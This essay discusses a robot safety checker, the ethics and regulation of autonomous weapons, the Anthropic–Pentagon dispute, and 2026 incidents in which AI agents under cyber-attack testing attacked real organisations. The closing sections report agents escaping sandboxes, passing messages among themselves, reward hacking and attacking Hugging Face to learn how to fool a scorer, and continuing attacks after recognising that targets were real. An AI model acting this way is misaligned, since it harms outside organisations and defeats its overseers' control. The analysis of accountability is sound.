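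The checker receives no input from the user, so the user cannot sway it with flattery, lies or a claim to be writing a novel. The idea comes from nuclear inspections, where one country wants to confirm what an object is and the other wants to keep the object's design secret. The inspection equipment has two separate sides and uses parts from both countries.

The researchers demonstrated the checking program, KnowDanger, on a Spot. The example request is "Put the metal cube in the shipping container", and the cube may be aluminium or uranium. It works roughly as follows:

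1. The language model turns the request into a plan, which goes to the checker.
2. The checker lists the possibilities it cannot rule out, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The method makes the list long enough to include the true answer at least, for example, 90 per cent of the time.
3. It consults a store of knowledge to discard unreasonable possibilities.
4. If it is still unsure, it considers a physical test, such as putting the cube on a scale or holding a Geiger counter to it. A test is worth running only if the chance that it will change the decision, multiplied by what is at stake, is greater than its cost.
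5. The robot carries out a plan that the checker finds safe, and silently drops one that is unsafe or that it cannot verify.

The choice of test can matter. A 10 cm cube of aluminium weighs 2.7 kg and one of uranium about 19 kg, so a scale would easily separate them. But a tungsten cube also weighs about 19 kg, and only the Geiger counter would show that it is not uranium.

Glaser and colleagues present a concept and a demonstration but give no figures for how often the checker blocks safe plans or passes dangerous ones. The 90 per cent guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones the researchers used to set up the method. A hostile user will look for cases that differ, so the guarantee is weakest against the people the box is meant to stop.

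A checker that does not hear the request has drawbacks too. Putting uranium in a container may be somebody's ordinary job at a licensed nuclear site, but the checker has to infer that from the surroundings because nobody can explain it. A user could also divide a harmful task into steps that each look innocent.

The box would have done little about the armed B1 in the Chinese broadcast. If a rifle has its own trigger and a soldier fires it by remote control, the robot's computer only receives commands to walk, and walking breaks no rule. The checker would need a sensor that recognised the rifle, and an army could remove the sensor or the whole box, or buy robots built without one. The box is more promising for a warehouse or a hospital, where the owner wants the rules enforced and the danger comes from a visitor or a disgruntled employee who can give the robot orders but cannot take it apart.

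## Autonomous weapons

A soldier who remotely fires a rifle mounted on a robot dog still chooses whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so its operator may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Reben also could not say whose finger his robot would prick, but an autonomous weapon is meant to kill, and the people it selects have not volunteered.

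The best-known philosophical argument against autonomous weapons is in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007). It is about later weapons that would learn from experience and act for reasons of their own. Sparrow saw nothing new in missiles that only chase a target or search for one. The US Air Force was developing a missile of this kind that would search 33 square miles for targets such as missile launchers and choose between three warhead settings.

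### Bombing soldiers who surrender

Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. Its sensors are working and its orders are clear. It knows what it is doing and has reasons for doing it. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it is taking revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and argues roughly as follows:

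1. An army fights justly only if it is possible to hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unfair to hold the designers responsible for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. It is unfair to hold the commander who sent it responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the weapon itself responsible.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. Therefore it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

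Sparrow says that the aircraft's actions would be unpredictable but not random. The KPBS reporter described Reben's robot in the same way, but Sparrow also means that the aircraft's actions would depend on internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, which it could revise as it learned. Sparrow therefore thinks of it more as a disobedient pilot than as a shell that the wind blows off course, which is also unpredictable but doesn't choose where it lands.

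However, acting for reasons can make a machine easier to predict than a stray shell. If the aircraft bombed the soldiers because it compared the cost of guarding them with the cost of a bomb, anyone who knew about this comparison could have foreseen that the aircraft would kill prisoners whenever guarding them cost more than a bomb. Whether the designers or the commander are to blame depends largely on whether they could have found out what the aircraft treated as a reason.

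### Deaths that nobody answers for

Sparrow believes that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know why they died and who is responsible. Rules of war, such as the ban on killing prisoners, also achieve little if no one can ever be prosecuted for breaking them.

He accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident in war, and objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible for the people they kill. His argument therefore depends on how often such deaths occur. Suppose the aircraft lawfully kills 480 enemy soldiers in a year and also bombs 20 who are surrendering. The commander can answer for the 480, because she had a military reason to send the aircraft to kill soldiers of that kind in that place. Only the other 20 deaths, 4 per cent of the total, might leave nobody responsible.

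Sparrow could reply that the commander did not choose any of the 480 either. He makes a similar complaint about anti-personnel mines, that nobody takes responsibility for who dies and who doesn't. But he accepts that an artillery officer is responsible for the deaths her shells cause, even though she doesn't know which soldiers they will kill. She can explain why her army was shelling that position, though not why one man died and his friend survived.

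### The designers, the commander and the aircraft

Sparrow agrees that the designers are to blame if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, he thinks the army took over responsibility by using it. He adds that any autonomous system may do things its designers neither predicted nor encouraged, and that blaming the designers for these would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

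Comparing designers to parents is misleading. Parents stop being responsible for a grown-up daughter mainly because she has become responsible for herself, which Sparrow denies the aircraft can be. Designers also have more control over an aircraft's goals than parents have over a daughter's, and they can test it many times before it is used. If they let a bomber learn to take revenge, they can be asked to justify that decision.

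Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible. Sparrow grants that this would be fair if autonomy meant only that a weapon sometimes killed the wrong people, because an officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will miss. But he thinks autonomy must mean something else, because armies expect "smart" weapons to be more reliable than ordinary ones, and it would be strange if making them more autonomous only made them less reliable. He concludes that the aircraft *could* disobey in some stronger sense, which he admits must remain "somewhat mysterious".

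This is the weakest part of Sparrow's argument. If autonomous weapons hit the right targets more often than artillery does, a commander who uses them has more influence over who dies, and it would be odd if that gave her a better excuse. The excuse has to come from the weapon's ability to disobey, but he doesn't explain what that ability is or why it should excuse her.

Himmelreich answers that a commander can still control the risk. In Sparrow's case, the commander could have kept the aircraft away from places where enemy troops were likely to surrender. The political scientist Marcus Schulzke spreads responsibility more widely. Officers and politicians limit what human soldiers may do through orders, training and rules of engagement, so he thinks they share responsibility for what happens within those limits. He would treat autonomous weapons the same way.

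A prosecutor might still find it difficult to convict anyone. Under command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they failed to prevent or punish crimes that they knew or should have known their subordinates were committing. A weapon cannot commit a crime, so the prosecutor would have to treat launching the aircraft as the commander's own act and prove that she knew enough about the danger.

Sparrow rules out putting the aircraft on trial because punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could destroy the aircraft or give its sensors electric shocks, but this would not be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that moved us. For it to count as punishment, we would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the aircraft if we later learned that another one had dropped the bomb. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war instead of a human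 soldier would still put one at risk.

Other critics deny that the aircraft decides anything. The philosopher Michael Robillard argues that a weapon's apparent decision was made earlier by its programmers. That is convincing if somebody wrote a rule that counts the burden of guarding prisoners and forgot to forbid killing them, but less convincing for a neural network, since none of the researchers who trained a model on insecure code decided that it should recommend poison. If neither the machine nor anybody else decided to kill the soldiers, their deaths could have been an accident, and a prosecutor would still have to show what the designers or the commander did wrong.

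### Child soldiers

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children make decisions in battle, but they don't fully understand the moral significance of what they do, so it is wrong to punish them for it. He thinks their commanders don't control them. The problem doesn't depend on children being unreliable, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. According to Sparrow, robots will probably be in the same position, too autonomous for anyone else to be responsible for them but not autonomous enough to be responsible for themselves.

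Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group active in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants responsible for the people those children killed. Kony wanted unjust killings, but they don't think their point depends on this, because arming children is negligent even for a permissible task. It is also negligent to let a learner drive off alone, even if he can almost drive.

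Simpson and Müller accept that such a responsibility gap can exist outside war. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, they say, nobody was fully responsible for it, although an English court convicted the boys of murder. The parents had not armed their sons or sent them out to kill anyone. An army does both with a robot, so its position is much more like Kony's than the parents'.

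The comparison with Kony works best for an army that has reason to distrust its robots. Unlike a child with a rifle, however, a robot might pass every reasonable test.

### How many mistakes are acceptable

Simpson and Müller apply the engineering idea of a "tolerance level" to robots that work well but not perfectly. A system's tolerance level is how reliable morality or the law requires it to be. If a bridge collapses under ordinary traffic because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses after a once-in-300-years rainstorm, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

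For some products, a single failure can't show whether the failure rate is acceptable. For example, a malaria drug might be allowed to make one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. One man's hallucinations don't show whether the drug meets this standard, so somebody has to count the cases. If the drug does meet it, the company may owe him compensation but is not to blame.

Public authorities would decide how often a military robot may attack people who have a right not to be attacked. Engineers would have to build the robot to that standard, and commanders would have to use it only in the conditions for which it was approved. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part, nobody would be to blame even if the robot still killed, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants.

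One objection is that the attacking army makes its own soldiers safer by imposing a new risk on civilians who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller discuss this using their extended version of an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose between several ways of reducing the danger.

| Policy | Risk of death afterwards | Expected deaths |
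|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Endanger a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Share the benefit equally | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Endangering a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, which would be hard to justify to them. Simpson and Müller argue that good military robots are more like the policy that protects half the people completely. They take the attacking soldiers out of danger and also make the enemy's civilians safer. Sharing the benefit equally would be fairer, but the robots cannot do that.

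They therefore require that the robots put civilians at less risk than an army of humans would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. If robots would kill 20 civilians in a district where human soldiers would kill 30, the army may use the robots. But if a better sensor would reduce the deaths to 12, the army must fit it first.

Their choice of baseline is open to question. They compare the robots to a dam that might burst but makes a valley safer overall, because the river would otherwise flood. But human soldiers are not a natural hazard like a river, since the army that offers civilians the safer robots is the one that would otherwise send the soldiers. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, makes this point against people who say that civilians would consent to the robots. He thinks consent under such a threat is more or less coerced.

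Human soldiers are a fair baseline only if the army would be justified in fighting with them. The comparison also has to count attacks that would not happen without the robots. Commanders may order more attacks when they have robots, just as police might use flash bangs more often if a robot delivered them.

### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has worked on developing autonomous weapons, believes robots could put civilians at less risk than soldiers do. As Sparrow summarises his case, a robot can take more risks than a soldier to be sure of its target. It could wait to see whether a man in a doorway is armed, even if he might shoot first. It does not get frightened or angry, its sensors may be better than human eyes, and it can quickly combine information from many sources. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", a part of the weapon's software that would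 make it comply with the rules of war.

Most of his evidence is about people. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

This is good evidence that soldiers behave worse than they should, but not that robots would behave better. The admissions were mainly about kicks, blows and broken property, and they do not show how many civilians died because a soldier was angry and how many because he mistook them for fighters. If mistakes cause most of the deaths, a robot that is worse than an angry soldier at telling civilians from fighters could kill more civilians than he would, even though it never gets angry.

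Sparrow describes several judgments that would be difficult for a robot. A man may carry a rifle because it is the local custom. A tank may be an old one in a playground. An unconscious soldier is no longer a lawful target, but may look just like a soldier lying in ambush. A robot would also have to decide whether destroying a target was worth the civilian deaths it would cause, which depends on what else the army could do and how the enemy would respond.

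In 2016 Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer doing this without human-level intelligence. AI models have improved a great deal since then and can now recognise a playground in a photograph and discuss the law on surrender. But a model that discusses the law well may still be too unreliable to choose whom to kill.

Arkin suggested letting a human monitor the robot's reasoning and intervene, and others have suggested having it ask for instructions when it is unsure. Sparrow replies that if we cannot trust a machine to make ethical judgments, we cannot trust it to recognise when its judgments are doubtful. That is too pessimistic, because someone who cannot diagnose a rash may still know that a doctor should look at it. A robot could follow a crude rule, such as always asking before it attacks a person who is lying still. It would often ask unnecessarily, and it could not ask at all if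 the enemy jammed its radio. Armies might be reluctant to accept such a rule, since jamming is one of the main reasons they want autonomous weapons.

Sparrow is less hostile to these weapons than his 2007 paper might suggest. He accepts that they could come to recognise military targets reliably in restricted settings with few civilians, such as combat between submarines or aircraft. Tanks also have distinctive shapes and heat patterns. The main difficulty in these settings would be recognising when an enemy had surrendered or could no longer fight.

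But he does not accept that a robot only has to do better than human soldiers, because an officer who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. This is true, but a robot that its makers have tested carefully may kill civilians without malice or negligence. If an army knowingly sent soldiers who would kill three civilians instead of a robot that would kill two, it would owe the third victim's family an explanation. It would need to show that killing by robot is wrong for some reason other than the number of deaths.

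### Killing without respect

Sparrow tries to identify what that might be. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that people must treat one another as persons even in war. According to Nagel, whatever one person does to another intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject", and the other person should be able to recognise that. A soldier who shoots at a machine-gunner to stop him firing can meet this requirement. A soldier who shoots the gunner's children to demoralise him cannot. Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument runs:

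1. It is wrong to kill an enemy without respecting his humanity.
2. To respect his humanity, somebody must consider him as a person who might have a right not to be attacked.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects him, nobody considers him in this way.
4. Therefore it is wrong to kill him with an autonomous weapon.

This argument does not depend on a responsibility gap. It would apply even if the weapon never hit a civilian and its commander accepted responsibility for everyone it killed.

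Sparrow himself raises the main objection, that the argument treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it is the killer, and respect depends on her attitude to the people she is trying to kill. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 km away. If using the missile is compatible with respect for the people targeted, using the robot seems to be too. Sparrow notes that the comparison could also make people more uneasy about the missile.

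Sparrow therefore makes a more modest argument. Mutilating a dead soldier's body causes the soldier no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared social understandings. A survey found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and Sparrow takes this as evidence that most people already think such killing treats the victims like vermin.

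The survey only weakly supports this, since people may dislike armed robots simply because they expect them to malfunction. Asking about a robot known to make fewer mistakes than soldiers would be more informative. Social understandings also change, and people may get used to these weapons if armies use them for long enough. Sparrow thinks this need not be a reason to wait. He compares the campaign for a ban with the one against chemical weapons at the start of the 20th century, when people still disagreed about whether those weapons were evil in themselves.

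He concedes that the case is much weaker than critics of autonomous weapons would like, but thinks it is enough to justify a treaty banning them. That is plausible if the robots would save few or no lives. If they would save many civilians, a ban would be hard to justify to the families of civilians who died so that enemy soldiers could be killed more respectfully.

### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase vague enough for people to support it without agreeing on what it requires. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning by proposing two conditions:

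- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for them.

Suppose a major launches a drone to destroy any tanks it finds during the next hour in an area ten kilometres square. After 40 minutes it finds a tank with a white flag on the turret and the crew standing beside it with their hands up. The drone recognises tanks by their shape and heat but cannot recognise surrender, so it attacks and kills the crew.

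The strike fails the tracking condition because the surrender was a decisive reason not to attack, but the drone would have attacked with or without the flag. If an operator had been watching through the drone's camera with enough time to call off the attack, the drone and the operator together could have responded to the surrender, even if the drone could not recognise the flag itself.

The strike meets the tracing condition if the major had trained with the drone, knew that it could not recognise surrender and understood that she would have to answer for the result. She may then be to blame for the crew's deaths, even though the drone was not under meaningful human control. But the manufacturer might have told her only that the drone hits 95 per cent of tanks, while an engineer there knew about the problem and assumed that his responsibility ended with the sale. In that case neither of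 them meets the condition, because the major accepted responsibility without understanding the weapon and the engineer did not accept responsibility.

Having a human approve every attack would not guarantee control either. An officer who has three seconds to approve an attack on a tank, shown as an icon on a screen, cannot see a white flag. Sparrow raised a similar worry in 2007 about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft.

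Sparrow's imaginary aircraft clearly fails the tracking condition, because it recognised that the soldiers were surrendering and bombed them anyway. An army could therefore reject it without first deciding who would be to blame. The two conditions are harder to apply when people disagree about which reasons are relevant, for example about how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge could justify. A treaty would need more specific rules that inspectors could check.

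### Talks in Geneva and weapons in use

Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Countries agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

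Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules immediately. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The 128 countries in the Convention make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Le Poidevin (2026) had already reported American and Russian resistance in September, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

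The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The concern about unpredictability is mainly a concern about control. A ban on targeting people would also cover predictable weapons, so it could appeal to those who accept Sparrow's argument from respect.

A treaty would need to define "unpredictable" carefully. A drone hunting for 12 tanks in an empty desert is unpredictable in one sense, because nobody knows which tank it will hit first, but its operator can be confident that it will hit a tank. The rules should be much stricter for a drone that might mistake an ambulance for a tank, even if such mistakes would be rare.

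One argument against binding rules, long made by the United States, is that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. Another is that a country may put its own soldiers at a disadvantage if it gives up autonomous weapons while its rivals don't. Such weapons can react faster than people and keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that once one country could use weapons that needed no human supervision, others would have a powerful incentive to follow.

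Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, as countries did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Simpson and Müller cite the mine ban as evidence that it is realistic to expect countries to give up a weapon. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might also leave out the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons.

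The main American policy on these weapons is a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012. The 2023 version required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so the directive did not require a human to approve every attack. It required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military developed or used them, but did not ban those weapons.

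It is hard to establish how often armies already let weapons choose their targets, because a drone that chooses its own target may look exactly like one with a pilot, and the best evidence is usually in software and records that the army keeps secret. A panel of UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that a drone had killed anyone while operating autonomously. Activists say that armies have deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently in some conflict zones, though not yet widely, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

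Armies also use AI to help people choose targets or plan operations. The US military says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That is reassuring only if those humans have enough time and information to reject the software's suggestions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over fully autonomous weapons reached the American courts. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's chief executive says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and simulations (Amodei, 2026). In January the department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic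 surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI systems were not reliable enough and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He did not claim that it is always wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill. In the passage that *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* reproduces, he accepts partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and says that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He said that Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

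The government's main reason was that elected leaders and the military, not a company, should decide how to fight. The Justice Department's Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. The restrictions therefore seem less burdensome, but the government objected to a supplier having any say in lawful military operations.

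The government also worried about what Claude might do in the middle of an operation. According to the appeal court opinion described in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, restrictions in Claude's training had already stopped it from carrying out some tasks that government users asked for. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also stresses this uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026).

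After negotiations failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record supporting the government's actions as "slim".

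On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a law on the security of government supply chains. The majority found that the department had ample support for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly restricts its products. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing.

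The two sides disagree partly because Anthropic was judging whether Claude was fit for a task, while the government was asserting its right to decide which lawful tasks to perform. A government can have that right and still be wrong about what a model can do. If a company believes its model is too unreliable to select targets, supplying it for that purpose would be reckless. Warning the army would not remove the problem, because the civilians at risk have not accepted the danger.

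The Pentagon is right that a supplier's restrictions can also be dangerous. A commander needs to know before a battle what her software will refuse to do, just as she needs to know whether a drone can recognise a white flag. Restrictions are much less dangerous when the company states them before the sale than when the army discovers them during an operation. If they cannot agree on terms, the army can buy a different model. Even Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, so the harder question is whether it may sell a model for some lawful military uses while refusing others.

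## AI agents that attacked real organisations in 2026

AI companies cannot know what a model can do without testing it. They test how well it can break into computers by having it attack computers set up for the purpose. The results help them decide what safeguards the model needs before release. In 2026, several models taking such tests broke into the systems of organisations that had never agreed to take part.

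### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. It left out the filters that normally stop its models from helping with attacks, because it wanted to know what they could do without them.

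OpenAI said in a technical report published on 26 August that, from 8 July, its agents got around their isolation through an internal service that supplied them with software. They left messages for one another on the service and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran commands on its live systems, took login details and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might have carried it out until 20 July.

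METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best figures on how many agents took part. Two employees of METR (a non-profit that tests AI models) and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, estimates in a summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

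The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could look there for why they attacked. OpenAI describes them as cheating by searching for the solutions to their tasks. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. METR says they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR understands that OpenAI had not included this check. If so, the agents could have passed by submitting their flags, without attacking anyone.

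METR's explanation is probably better, because it accounts for why the agents continued after they had the flags. Greenblatt adds that some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks. The investigators relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long records, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether its safeguards had been adequate.

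On either explanation, the agents were trying to get a better score and were not hostile to Hugging Face. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the creator did not intend. OpenAI found examples in the training of the models involved. One agent was told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. Such cheating became more common as training went on. OpenAI did not want its agents to cheat, but it had chosen what to reward, as had the manufacturer of Matthias's lift.

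### What OpenAI knew before the attack

The first signs appeared in May, during training on ordinary office and research tasks. An agent couldn't access the online files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to reach the internet through the internal software service. A few days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

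On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and discovered the message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it had found and told the supplier about the weakness. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents began to get out by a new route.

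OpenAI could have foreseen an attack like the one in July, because it had already seen agents leave their sandboxes and use systems without permission, though nobody there could have predicted which agent would find the new route, or when. The precautions it took after 4 July were too narrow. They closed particular gaps, although the agents had shown that they would look for gaps whenever their tasks were difficult.

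OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the model to persist, and its staff had seen the messages on 27 June, but it is less clear when anyone realised how many of the tasks were impossible. The combination of the three may still have been unexpected.

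The size of the attack was harder to foresee. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and a careful engineer might not have expected hundreds of them to divide up the work. But the most important precaution, blocking every agent's access to the internet, would have been the same for one agent as for 700.

Whether OpenAI was reckless or only negligent depends on who knew what. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the message board or its significance. If the person who restarted the tests did not understand it either, they may not have knowingly taken an unjustified risk. But staff had found agents in control of a shared service two days earlier. A careful company would have made sure that whoever approved the restart knew the whole history, so OpenAI was at least negligent.

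OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a fair defence of the team that noticed something odd in May, since large companies receive many alarms and most turn out not to matter, but it is a weak defence of the restart in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them.

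### Three organisations and an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

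The most serious case involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login details and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its data. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A third model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

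Anthropic attributes these incidents more to mistakes in how people set up and ran the tests than to the models' aims. That explanation is convincing for the third model, which stopped, but less so for Opus 4.7, because a wrong instruction about the internet does not explain why the model continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have.

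Anthropic had told its models to attack and had set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Anyone who knew that the models had internet access could have foreseen that following these instructions might lead them to attack real systems. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection, but both could have found out. Anthropic lists precautions that might have helped, such as checking every possible internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. Both companies were therefore probably negligent, although Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, did not ignore an alarm.

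An automatic alarm for any connection to an outside computer would have been a more reliable way to catch the incidents than reading a sample of the records afterwards. The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Somebody who read 3,000 runs chosen at random would have had an 88 per cent chance of missing all six.

### A question about medical spending

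OpenAI's review of its past tests and training also found that on 18 June (19 June in Australia), an agent researching medical spending had tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. The agent then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

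Nobody had asked this agent to attack anything. Its task was as acceptable as the security robot's patrol of a shopping centre, and someone who knew only the task would have had no reason to expect a break-in. But OpenAI's agents had already tried to get around barriers in May when files were missing, and some of its staff had noticed forbidden internet access about three weeks before the Medicare incident. This kind of incident was therefore foreseeable, though less clearly than in July, when staff had more warning that an agent might break into a stranger's website.

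OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government is much easier to judge. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, and it used an address for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company learned of its agents' part | When it told the organisation |
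|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it had not reached one of them by 30 July |
| Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

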